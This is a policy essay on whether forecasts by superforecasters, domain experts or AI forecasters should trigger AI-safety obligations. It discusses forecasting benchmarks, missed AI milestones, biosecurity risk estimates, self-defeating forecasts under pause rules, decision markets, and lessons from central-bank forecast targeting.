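ForecastBench, a larger benchmark, gives similar results but is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, takes half the questions from forecasting platforms and generates the other half from data such as stock prices. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The institute acknowledges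 that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned to survey superforecasters again in the fall.

A more serious problem for regulation is that entrants could see a recent market price for each question that came from a forecasting platform. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the price they had seen and found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The benchmark's own standard models scored 68.1 with the price, but copying it would have scored 70.9. Without the price they scored 51.5, while always answering 50 percent scores 50. The best systems do more research and would probably do better than these models without a price, but nobody has published a comparison of the best systems' scores with and without one.

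Good Judgment describes a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, but according to its explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A regulator will usually have no good market price to give the system when asking whether one company's unreleased model will cause a disaster.

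### AI forecasters as the indicator

A regulator could now reasonably use AI forecasters for questions that settle within months. In June 2026 Abaluck wanted human forecasts to supplement AI forecasts until the AI forecasters matched superforecasters, and the contests since then suggest that they roughly have. AI forecasts are also cheap enough for a regulator to request a new one every day. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes paying $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

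Asking several AI models is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because they tend to be wrong together. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. If k forecasters have equally large errors and each pair has correlation ρ, the share of the error variance that remains after averaging is:

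ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

Averaging three forecasters with independent errors leaves a third of the error variance of a single forecaster. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, about 85 percent remains, and averaging even a hundred such models would leave 77 percent. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, if three of Abaluck's evaluators all give a low probability of disaster, the regulator learns much less than it would from three independent opinions.

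Adding more bots can make the forecast worse. In the summer contest, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A statute that let every qualified company enter an evaluator and gave their forecasts equal weight could therefore produce a poor forecast even if some of the evaluators were excellent.

### AI milestones that arrived early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that then happened:

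| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

If a law had imposed a duty once superforecasters gave one of these results a 25 percent chance, their 2022 forecasts would not have triggered it for any of the four. The experts did better but still thought three of the four results fairly unlikely. General improvements in language models probably drove all four results, so the misses are not independent evidence. The participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

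A regulator would not rely on a forecast from three years earlier, so the record of more recent forecasts matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters. In a survey that began on April 20, 2026, panelists forecast how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

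If task length had grown at a steady exponential rate toward the experts' forecast, it would have reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in early December. A company that timed its safeguards to that forecast would have been about seven months late. The delay matters because the main supposed advantage of forecast-based triggers is extra time to prepare.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected a top score of 88 percent on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual top score was 81 percent. They underestimated the top score on Cybench, a hacking test, by a larger amount. A duty triggered by the coding forecast would have started somewhat early, while one triggered by the hacking forecast would have started too late. A regulator cannot correct both errors by adding the same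 margin to every forecast.

Tying obligations to the median forecast can make them more likely to start late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecasts for a hard coding test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030. A rule based on the median would not reflect that quarter's view until more forecasters shared it.

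Dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make an even worse trigger. LEAP's spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If those forecasts are right, nobody will be able to score them for more than 20 years. The experts' medians also imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so a law that began preparations in 2045, five years before their median date, would run a substantial risk of starting too late.

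Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also move back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that during 2025, researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates later, and that in 2026, two of them moved theirs earlier. A duty tied to those forecasts could have lapsed in 2025 and started again a few months later.

Before paying for a panel of forecasters, a regulator should check whether the panel is more accurate than a trend line. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helped the algorithm, so it might have missed the sudden AI results. But a trend line costs almost nothing and is hard for lobbyists to influence.

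### Forecasts of biological harm

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters in 2025. It asked them to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

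Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had. The experts' main forecast of 0.3 percent was therefore out of date, since they had put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI reached that level. With the 0.8 percent cutoff from the earlier pause example, a regulator using the main forecast would not have acted, but one who combined the test result with the conditional forecast would have. This is a good reason to have forecasters estimate the risk at a given level of capability and have testers determine whether a model has reached it.

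The survey also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The measures would thus avert about 68 percent of the risk, which is the r in the break-even formula. If society values each of 100,000 lives at $10 million, the harm is $1 trillion and the measures are worth up to:

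0.0125 × 0.68 × $1 trillion = $8.5 billion a year

A later experiment gives some reason to think these risk estimates are too high. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models, some of them with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results:

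| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median virologist | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, but overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory. A regulator who had noticed the first error and raised every forecast to compensate would have made the second error worse. The laboratory study used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Still, if AI had helped as much as forecasters expected, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished all three tasks, but only about four did.

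### Why forecasters keep disagreeing

Before they saw the laboratory results, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. These two figures differ by a factor of 200. If one forecaster starts at 0.005 percent and another at 1 percent, and both double their estimates because of the same new evidence, they move to 0.01 percent and 2 percent, which still differ by a factor of 200.

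People also disagree about what the evidence means. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about what would follow if AI could automate AI research. Some observers expect such automation to transform the economy, while others doubt that faster research would have that much effect. Better tests of AI research ability would not settle this dispute, because both sides could accept the results and still disagree about the economic effects.

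Forecasters' estimates move closer together when an experiment bears directly on their reasoning. After seeing the laboratory results and one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the middle half of the estimates covered a much narrower range. But closer agreement doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate, and seeing other people's answers could have brought the estimates together even if nobody had learned anything about outbreaks.

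### How long it takes to check a forecast of catastrophe

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed cap, an assessor might say that a company creates a 1 percent risk of takeover each month, while another says 3 percent. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be right. If the risk is constant and no takeover happens for n company-months, the odds in favor of the lower estimate become:

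(0.99 / 0.97)^n

One quiet month moves the odds from even to only about 1.02 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, the regulator needs:

n = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.97) ≈ 147 company-months

With three companies, that takes about four years. The AI Futures Project's 18-month example covers only 54 company-months. If all 54 passed without an incident, the odds would be about 3 to 1, and by then the decisions that depended on the estimate would already have been made.

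The wait grows as the risks get smaller:

| Monthly risks to tell apart | Quiet company-months needed | Time with three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 percent | 12 | 4 months |
| 1 and 3 percent | 147 | 4 years |
| 0.1 and 0.3 percent | 1,495 | 42 years |

Waiting for this evidence is also dangerous. Even if the true risk were only 1 percent per company-month, the chance of getting through 147 company-months without a takeover would be 23 percent. A regulator who insisted on this kind of evidence would therefore probably see a catastrophe before getting a reassuring answer. The regulator can still examine how well the assessors reason, but the outcomes will not show in time which assessor was right.

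### Testing forecasters on more frequent events

Abaluck proposes testing forecasters on events that happen often enough to produce a track record. Besides release dates and benchmark scores, he suggests security incidents short of disaster and signs that models can copy themselves without human help. As the table shows, if one forecaster gave such an incident a 10 percent chance each month and another gave it 30 percent, a few months without an incident could help show which forecaster was more accurate.

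Whether this helps depends on how well forecasting skill carries over between different kinds of questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. Superforecasters also seem to have predicted the laboratory experiment better than the virologists did, although the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Skill at forecasting geopolitical events may therefore carry over to an unfamiliar biology experiment.

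Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. But for the four AI results, the experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. A regulator who had tested both groups on a mixture of subjects would have seen no reason to prefer the experts for AI. Regulators therefore need to test forecasters on questions close in subject to the forecasts that will trigger duties.

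Forecasters' accuracy, even on closely related questions, may not show whose forecasts of catastrophes to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters may still be better at judging catastrophes, but the regulator cannot settle the argument by keeping only them, because they disagree about as much as everyone else. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory experiment had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01 to about 0.7 percent.

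Forecasters can still improve an estimate by testing parts of it against intermediate events. The chance of an AI-assisted epidemic depends on how many people try to cause one, how much AI helps them in the laboratory, and how far a released pathogen spreads. Experiments like Active Site's can test how much AI helps with laboratory work. But if the number of attackers remains uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the overall risk, however well forecasters predict the experiments' results.

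It would make sense for a forecast to trigger duties only if the forecasters have a record of predicting that kind of event. If a panel had accurately predicted dozens of hacking-test results, its forecasts of such results could reasonably trigger an order to improve security before the next model arrives. The same record would be weak support for a pause based on the panel's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. A government that still wanted a pause would have to justify relying on an estimate that nobody can check in time.

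### Fixed cutoffs depend on forecasts too

The poor record on milestones also counts against fixed cutoffs, because choosing one requires lawmakers to guess what future models will be able to do. Lawmakers who consulted the 2022 tournament's participants would have based their rules on the same low expectations of AI progress. Forecasters at least write down their probabilities, so others can find the errors, whereas lawmakers who choose a fixed cutoff rarely publish a probability that anyone could score. Forecasters can also revise their estimates. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040.

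A fixed cutoff can work even when nobody foresees the danger. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold has to assess the model's risks whether or not anyone expected it to be good at virology. A capability trigger based on the virology test would have imposed a duty as soon as testers saw o3's result in April 2025. If the duty had depended on when the panel expected AI to match the virologists, most participants' forecasts would have delayed it for years.

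The capability trigger would have been early by another measure, since AI models from that summer gave novices no detectable help in a laboratory experiment. Extra testing of o3 would have been a small burden on its developer, but a long ban on its release would have kept a useful model from biologists because of a danger the experiment did not find.

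## What happens when a forecast changes the future it predicts?

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) points out that a company's sales forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts, because managers who see a low forecast may offer discounts and so raise sales. A forecast that triggers a pause in AI development can also change the outcome it predicts. If a pause would prevent a disaster, an accurate forecaster who expects the pause should predict little harm, but a forecast of little harm does not trigger a pause. The contests between professional forecasters and bots could not reveal this problem, because a forecast of Tesla's deliveries does little to change them.

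### A rule with no correct forecast

Suppose a disaster is 20 percent likely if a company carries on and 2 percent likely if it pauses, and the law requires a pause whenever the forecast is 10 percent or more.

| Published forecast | What the company does | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Pauses | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | Pauses | 2 percent |
| 9 percent | Carries on | 20 percent |
| 2 percent | Carries on | 20 percent |

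If forecasters publish a figure of 10 percent or more, the correct figure becomes 2 percent, and if they publish anything lower, it becomes 20 percent. They therefore can't publish a correct forecast, however much they know.

The rule breaks down only when a pause would lower a model's risk from above the cutoff to below it, and those are the models lawmakers would most want to pause. If the risk were 40 percent without a pause and 12 percent with one, and 12 percent were still above the cutoff, forecasters could say 12 percent, the company would pause, and the forecast would be right.

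A regulator could make a correct forecast possible by acting at random. If a forecast of exactly 10 percent leads to a pause with probability q, that forecast is correct when:

20(1 − q) + 2q = 10, so q = 10/18 = 5/9

This is a poor solution, because four times in nine the company carries on with a 20 percent risk of disaster. The forecast also stops being informative. If a model's risk were 60 percent without a pause and 2 percent with one, the regulator would have to pause about 86 percent of the time, but the correct forecast would still be 10 percent. To choose q, the regulator would already need to know the underlying risk, and would then have little use for the forecast.

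### When a public prediction can be correct

Economists have argued about this since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) gave conditions under which a forecaster can allow for the reaction and still be right. If P is the published prediction and R(P) is the result after people have reacted to it, the prediction is correct if R(P) = P. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that such a prediction exists if R is continuous and bounded.

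For probabilities, graphing R(P) against P shows why. The curve is on or above the diagonal line R(P) = P when P is 0, and on or below it when P is 100 percent, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. In the pause example, the curve drops from 20 to 2 percent at the cutoff, passing from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

Lawmakers could remove the jump by making the duty stricter as the forecast rises. It might start at a forecast of 5 percent and become a full pause at 15 percent, with the risk falling in proportion. Between those points:

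R(P) = 20 − 18 × (P − 5) / 10

The correct forecast is then about 10.4 percent. For a model with a 40 percent risk without any duty and a 4 percent risk with a full pause, it would be about 12.6 percent. The more dangerous model now has the higher forecast, so a regulator who knows how well the duty works can calculate the underlying risk. But the forecasts differ by only 2.2 points when one model is twice as dangerous as the other, so a small forecasting error would badly mislead the regulator.

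Forecasters also have to know R, and Palacio-Vera notes that this includes knowing how far people will believe the prediction, and that forecasters may never find the correct prediction even if it exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in an economy with uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. For AI, forecasters would have to predict how dangerous the model is, whether the regulator will enforce the pause, and whether the company will obey.

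### Lessons from bank supervision and monetary policy

In the early 2000s, bank supervisors considered a similar trigger, though they were sceptical of automatic rules. Several economists had proposed that supervisors intervene automatically whenever a bank's risk premium, the extra interest it pays on its debt because it might fail, reached a cutoff. *Self-Destroying Prophecies?* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) describes a possible flaw. If supervisors always rescue a bank when its premium reaches 5 percent, investors who expect the rescue will not demand 5 percent. The premium then never reaches the cutoff, so supervisors never step in, even though the bank may fail without a rescue.

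Birchler and Facchinetti also give an example of a rule that works, in which supervisors always halve a bank's risk of failure. A premium of 3 percent then implies a risk of about 3 percent after the intervention and 6 percent before it, and investors and supervisors both turn out to be right. But if supervisors aim for the same final risk at every bank, the premium no longer shows which banks are in trouble. The AI Futures Project's cap could have the same effect. If companies adjust their plans until each creates a 1 percent risk per month, the final estimates will not show which company would be most dangerous without the cap. Assessors would also have to report their estimates for the original plans.

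Real investors seem to anticipate what supervisors will do. Birchler and Facchinetti cite research by DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, who found that the premiums of troubled banks fell after unexpectedly bad inspections, apparently because investors expected supervisors to step in. The falling premiums were therefore not good news about those banks' condition.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) describes a related problem for central banks. Suppose a central bank promises to adjust interest rates until private forecasters expect 2 percent inflation. A forecaster who sees inflation coming also expects the bank to stop it, and so predicts 2 percent. The bank then sees only forecasts of 2 percent and doesn't learn that it needs to raise rates. In the paper's model, strictly targeting private forecasts usually leaves no equilibrium, meaning no state in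 which everyone's expectations are consistent with the policy.

They also found that looser rules based on forecasts are prone to having more than one equilibrium. This could happen with AI if a pause at one company let a more reckless rival take the lead. Suppose a pause were required when the forecast risk of disaster passed 10 percent, and the actual risk were 8 percent without the pause and 12 percent with it. A forecast of 8 percent would be correct because it would not trigger the pause, and a forecast of 12 percent would also be correct because it would. The risk would therefore depend on which of the two the forecasters chose.

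Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott show that market prices and a decision-maker's own information complement each other, so a bank regulator can't simply replace inspectors with a market. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) finds that a government sometimes does best by committing in advance to rely less on prices. Supporters of advisory forecasts can therefore make their case even if forecasters are accurate.

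### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model stable if, once it is in use, no other model would better predict the resulting outcomes. Developers often search for such a model by retraining on the latest outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this search succeeds under certain conditions, including that small changes in the model have only small effects on outcomes.

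A cutoff violates that condition. If disasters were common enough to measure, forecasters in the pause example would see harm in 20 percent of cases and forecast 20 percent. After a round of pauses, they would see harm in 2 percent of cases and forecast 2 percent, and the cycle would start again.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can always achieve calibration if they choose their forecasts partly at random. In the pause example, they could publish 10 percent five times in nine and 9.99 percent the other four times. Disaster would follow about 10 percent of the time overall, so their record would look excellent, but the risk in any one case would be either 2 or 20 percent. Perdomo gives a similar example in which forecasts pass very demanding calibration tests but explain none of the variation in outcomes. When a forecast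 affects the result, the calibration that the break-even formula depends on is therefore weaker evidence that the forecast is good.

Rewarding accuracy can make matters worse, because forecasters can improve their scores by making the future easier to predict. Suppose a model has a 5 percent risk of causing harm, and a pause would reduce that to 0.5 percent. An honest forecast of 5 percent does not trigger a pause and has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. If the forecaster says 10 percent, the company pauses, harm becomes very unlikely, and the expected score improves to 0.014. The forecaster gains by causing an unnecessary pause, even with no outside interest in the result.

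### Forecasting harm if nobody acts

A regulator can avoid the circularity by asking how likely harm is if there is no pause. In the original example, the answer is 20 percent whether or not a pause follows, so the forecast can trigger the pause and still be correct. Abaluck's evaluators would forecast this way.

The disadvantage is that once a forecast triggers a pause, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. A prediction market on the question would have to cancel the trades and refund the money. The regulator could score only the forecasts that did not lead to a pause. Forecasters who underestimated the risk might eventually be caught, but one who exaggerated it enough to trigger a pause every time would never be scored. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers a teacher who warns students that they will fail. If the warning makes them study and pass,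 it looks false, and it becomes hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

Refunding the trades also gives the best-informed traders a reason to mislead the regulator. Suppose the market price implies a 5 percent risk without a pause, and a trader has evidence that the risk is 15 percent. If the trader pushes the price to 15 percent, the company must pause, the market cancels the trades, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader stops at 9.9 percent, just below the cutoff, the company carries on and the trader can expect a profit, because 9.9 percent is closer to the truth than 5 percent.

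### Decision markets and the need for lotteries

The economist Robin Hanson proposed making decisions with such conditional markets, one for each possible action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B 80 percent. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert only corrects A's forecast, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by also pushing B's forecast below 70 percent, so that the manager hires A and the expert can profit from correcting A's forecast.

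Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can generally make honest forecasting the best strategy for a series of experts if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extend this result to any decision rule that ever gives an action no chance of being chosen. They also show how to restore the incentive to be honest, at least for experts who consider one forecast at a time. The decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, and divide the reward by the probability it gave the action taken.

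For an AI pause, the regulator would therefore decide by lottery when the forecast is above the cutoff, perhaps requiring a pause 99 percent of the time and waiving it 1 percent of the time. Forecasts of harm without a pause would be scored only after a waiver, so their rewards would have to be 100 times larger. A $10,000 payment would become $1 million, or $10 million if the waiver probability were 0.1 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as this probability approaches zero.

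The waivers themselves would cost far more. In the example, a waiver raises the risk of disaster from 2 to 20 percent. If the disaster would cause $500 billion of harm, each waiver adds $90 billion of expected harm. A 1 percent chance of a waiver therefore adds $900 million of expected harm to every decision. Some catastrophes would also leave nobody alive to collect the reward.

A regulator would probably not honour such a lottery. Chen and colleagues concede that even a manager could not credibly promise to risk hiring the slower developer to keep traders honest. An official who had just published a 20 percent forecast of disaster would face strong pressure to ignore a draw that let the company carry on. If forecasters expected the official to ignore the draw, the lottery would no longer give them a reason to be honest.

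Lotteries are much cheaper for light duties or close decisions. In the earlier example with a break-even probability of 0.8 percent, waiving the $2 billion pause at a forecast of 0.9 percent would cost society $250 million on average, so a 1 percent chance of a waiver would cost $2.5 million. Such a lottery could produce some evidence about forecasts near the cutoff. But Chen and colleagues' result holds only if a waiver is possible at every forecast, including the most alarming ones.

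Secrecy may help where a lottery is unacceptable. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under certain technical conditions, a fixed decision rule can reward honesty if experts submit their forecasts simultaneously without seeing one another's, because none of them can be sure which decision will follow. Abaluck's evaluators could work this way, since they would forecast independently. But the uncertainty would disappear if everyone knew that a model was far above the cutoff. AI evaluators need no payment, which weakens the incentive to mislead, but the regulator would still lack forecasts with known outcomes to help it decide which evaluators to trust.

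### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even a perfect forecast of harm *given* no pause may differ from the harm that would follow if the regulator *decided* against a pause. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, with a 20 percent risk that a pause would cut to 2 percent, while the other nine carry a 1 percent risk. Forecasters can't tell the two kinds apart, but the regulator's inspectors can, and the regulator pauses only the dangerous ones. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

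Harm given a pause: 2 percent

Harm given no pause: 1 percent

Pauses seem to double the risk, although each one actually cuts it by 90 percent. Statisticians call this confounding. The inspectors' findings influence both the decision to pause and the chance of harm, so a pause is a sign of danger. If the regulator stopped pausing models altogether, the average risk would be:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percent

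This is a causal, or counterfactual, forecast. If the law required a pause at 2 percent, this forecast would trigger it, but the conditional forecast would not.

Taking the decision away from the inspectors does not fully solve the problem. Suppose traders in January forecast the harm that will occur if no pause begins by June. Under a strict rule, a company will avoid a pause only if the forecast stays low until June, probably because the news was reassuring. The January price will therefore understate the danger of carrying on regardless of the news. Random waivers would remove this bias, because a company that avoided a pause by luck would be no safer than one that had to pause, but they have the drawbacks described above.

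Abaluck accepts this gap, writing that conditional forecasts "do not reveal the right action". The causal clause in his question template leaves the gap open because it covers the harm a model causes, not how much of that harm a pause would prevent. A high conditional forecast can still be a good reason to send in auditors, who could then compare the possible responses.

### Which problems compute and capability triggers share

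A compute threshold avoids this circularity. Auditing a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP does not change that number, even if the audit leads to safeguards that make the model harmless. A test result likewise remains a correct measurement of the model tested.

Companies react to these triggers, for example by training a slightly smaller model or removing a hazardous skill. Perdomo and colleagues treat such reactions as a special case of performative prediction. But a company that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has used less computation, so the regulator still measures the indicator correctly, even if the model is no safer.

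With all three kinds of trigger, nobody can observe what would have happened without the duty. If every model above 10^25 FLOP undergoes safety tests and none causes a disaster, nobody can be sure whether the tests prevented one. Comparing larger models with smaller ones would not settle it, because disasters are rare and the companies that train the largest models may also employ more safety staff. This makes it hard to tell whether lawmakers chose a good cutoff, but a regulator can still check a FLOP count or repeat a test. To check a forecast of harm, the regulator would need to know whether the harm would have occurred without the duty.

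Forecasts of capability can avoid much of this difficulty if they trigger a duty that has little effect on the capability itself. A law might require a company to secure its computers once forecasters give its next model a 30 percent chance of passing a hacking test by March. Better security should have little effect on the test result, so the forecast can still be accurate after triggering the duty, and the regulator can score it in March. If the same forecast triggered a pause in training, there might be no new model to test in March, and the forecast would again have changed the event it predicted.

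## What monetary policy and budget rules show

A central bank that expects high inflation usually raises interest rates, which lowers inflation and can make its own forecast look wrong. A forecast-based trigger for AI regulation would create the same feedback, yet many central banks still act on forecasts. In 2012 and 2013, the American and British central banks tied promises about interest rates to numerical conditions, including levels of unemployment. Unemployment reached those levels much sooner than the banks expected, and neither bank raised rates when it did.

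### Why central banks act on forecasts

Interest rates affect inflation slowly. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people and companies spend less, and prices respond later still. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, puts the delay between a rate change and its effect on inflation at 1.5 to 2 years. A central bank that waited for high inflation before raising rates would have to put up with it for about that long.

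Svensson's solution is for the bank to aim at its own forecast. It should choose the interest rate at which it expects inflation two years ahead to equal its target, which is typically 2 percent. A simplified version of his model has two equations, in which the output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain:

Inflation next year = inflation now + a × output gap now

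Output gap next year = b × output gap now − c × (interest rate − inflation now)

The interest rate affects output after one year and inflation after two. Suppose a, b and c are all 0.5, inflation is 3 percent, and output is 1 percent below its sustainable level. Working through the equations gives:

Forecast inflation in two years = 3 − 0.25 × interest rate

An interest rate of 4 percent brings the inflation forecast to 2 percent. If output were 2 percent below its sustainable level, the right rate would be 1 percent, because the weaker economy would already be lowering inflation. A rule based only on current inflation would set the same rate in both cases.

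Random shocks during the two years will push inflation away from the forecast, so missing the target does not prove that the bank made a mistake. But outsiders can immediately compare a published forecast with the target and question the reasoning behind it. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* names the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the most striking examples of banks that set policy this way and discuss their projections in public.

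Forecast targeting avoids the contradiction in an automatic pause because the forecast already includes the central bank's response. The bank adjusts the interest rate until the forecast is acceptable. Similarly, under the AI Futures Project's risk cap, a company would change its plans until assessors put its risk below the limit. Abaluck's tripwire instead attaches one response, a pause, to a forecast that assumes no pause.

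This approach depends on knowing how strongly the response affects the outcome. If interest rates had half the effect the bank expected, a 4 percent rate in the first example would leave inflation at 2.5 percent, and the bank could learn from the error. An AI regulator would need to know how much a safeguard or a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

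### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

In late 2012 the Federal Reserve was holding its main interest rate near zero and expected to keep it there until at least mid-2015. That date depended on an economic forecast, and the Fed had already moved it back twice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*.

That December the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with conditions. It expected the near-zero rate to remain appropriate at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent and projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5 percent. Longer-term inflation expectations also had to remain stable.

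The Fed used a measurement for unemployment and a forecast for inflation. Officials could wait for the monthly unemployment figures, but if they had waited for inflation itself to pass 2.5 percent, their response would have come too late to stop it from rising further for a year or more.

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) record the arguments for and against the change. Supporters thought numerical conditions would help the public work out how economic news would affect the date of the first rate increase. A few members preferred a description in words, partly because people might mistake the numbers for the Fed's long-run goals. A few also worried that people would expect an immediate rate increase once unemployment reached 6.5 percent. Others replied that the chairman could explain what the numbers meant. Ben Bernanke, then chairman, told reporters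 that the conditions were "thresholds, not triggers", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference*.

Unemployment was 7.7 percent when the Fed made this decision. In projections from the same meeting, most policymakers expected it to be between 6.8 and 7.3 percent in late 2014 and between 6.0 and 6.6 percent a year later (Federal Reserve, 2012). It fell to 6.3 percent in April 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014), so it passed the threshold about a year earlier than most of them had expected. The lowest of the 19 policymakers' projections for late 2014, 6.1 percent, was more accurate than those in the middle.

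The Fed had already dropped the number by then. At a press conference in March 2014, Janet Yellen, the new chair, explained that the labor market had improved faster, and inflation had been lower, than the Fed expected. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014), she said the threshold had been a useful guide because the Fed knew the economy was far from full employment while unemployment was above 6.5 percent. Closer to the goal, she said, the Fed needed to look at many other indicators, because it had never considered unemployment alone a sufficient measure of the labor market.

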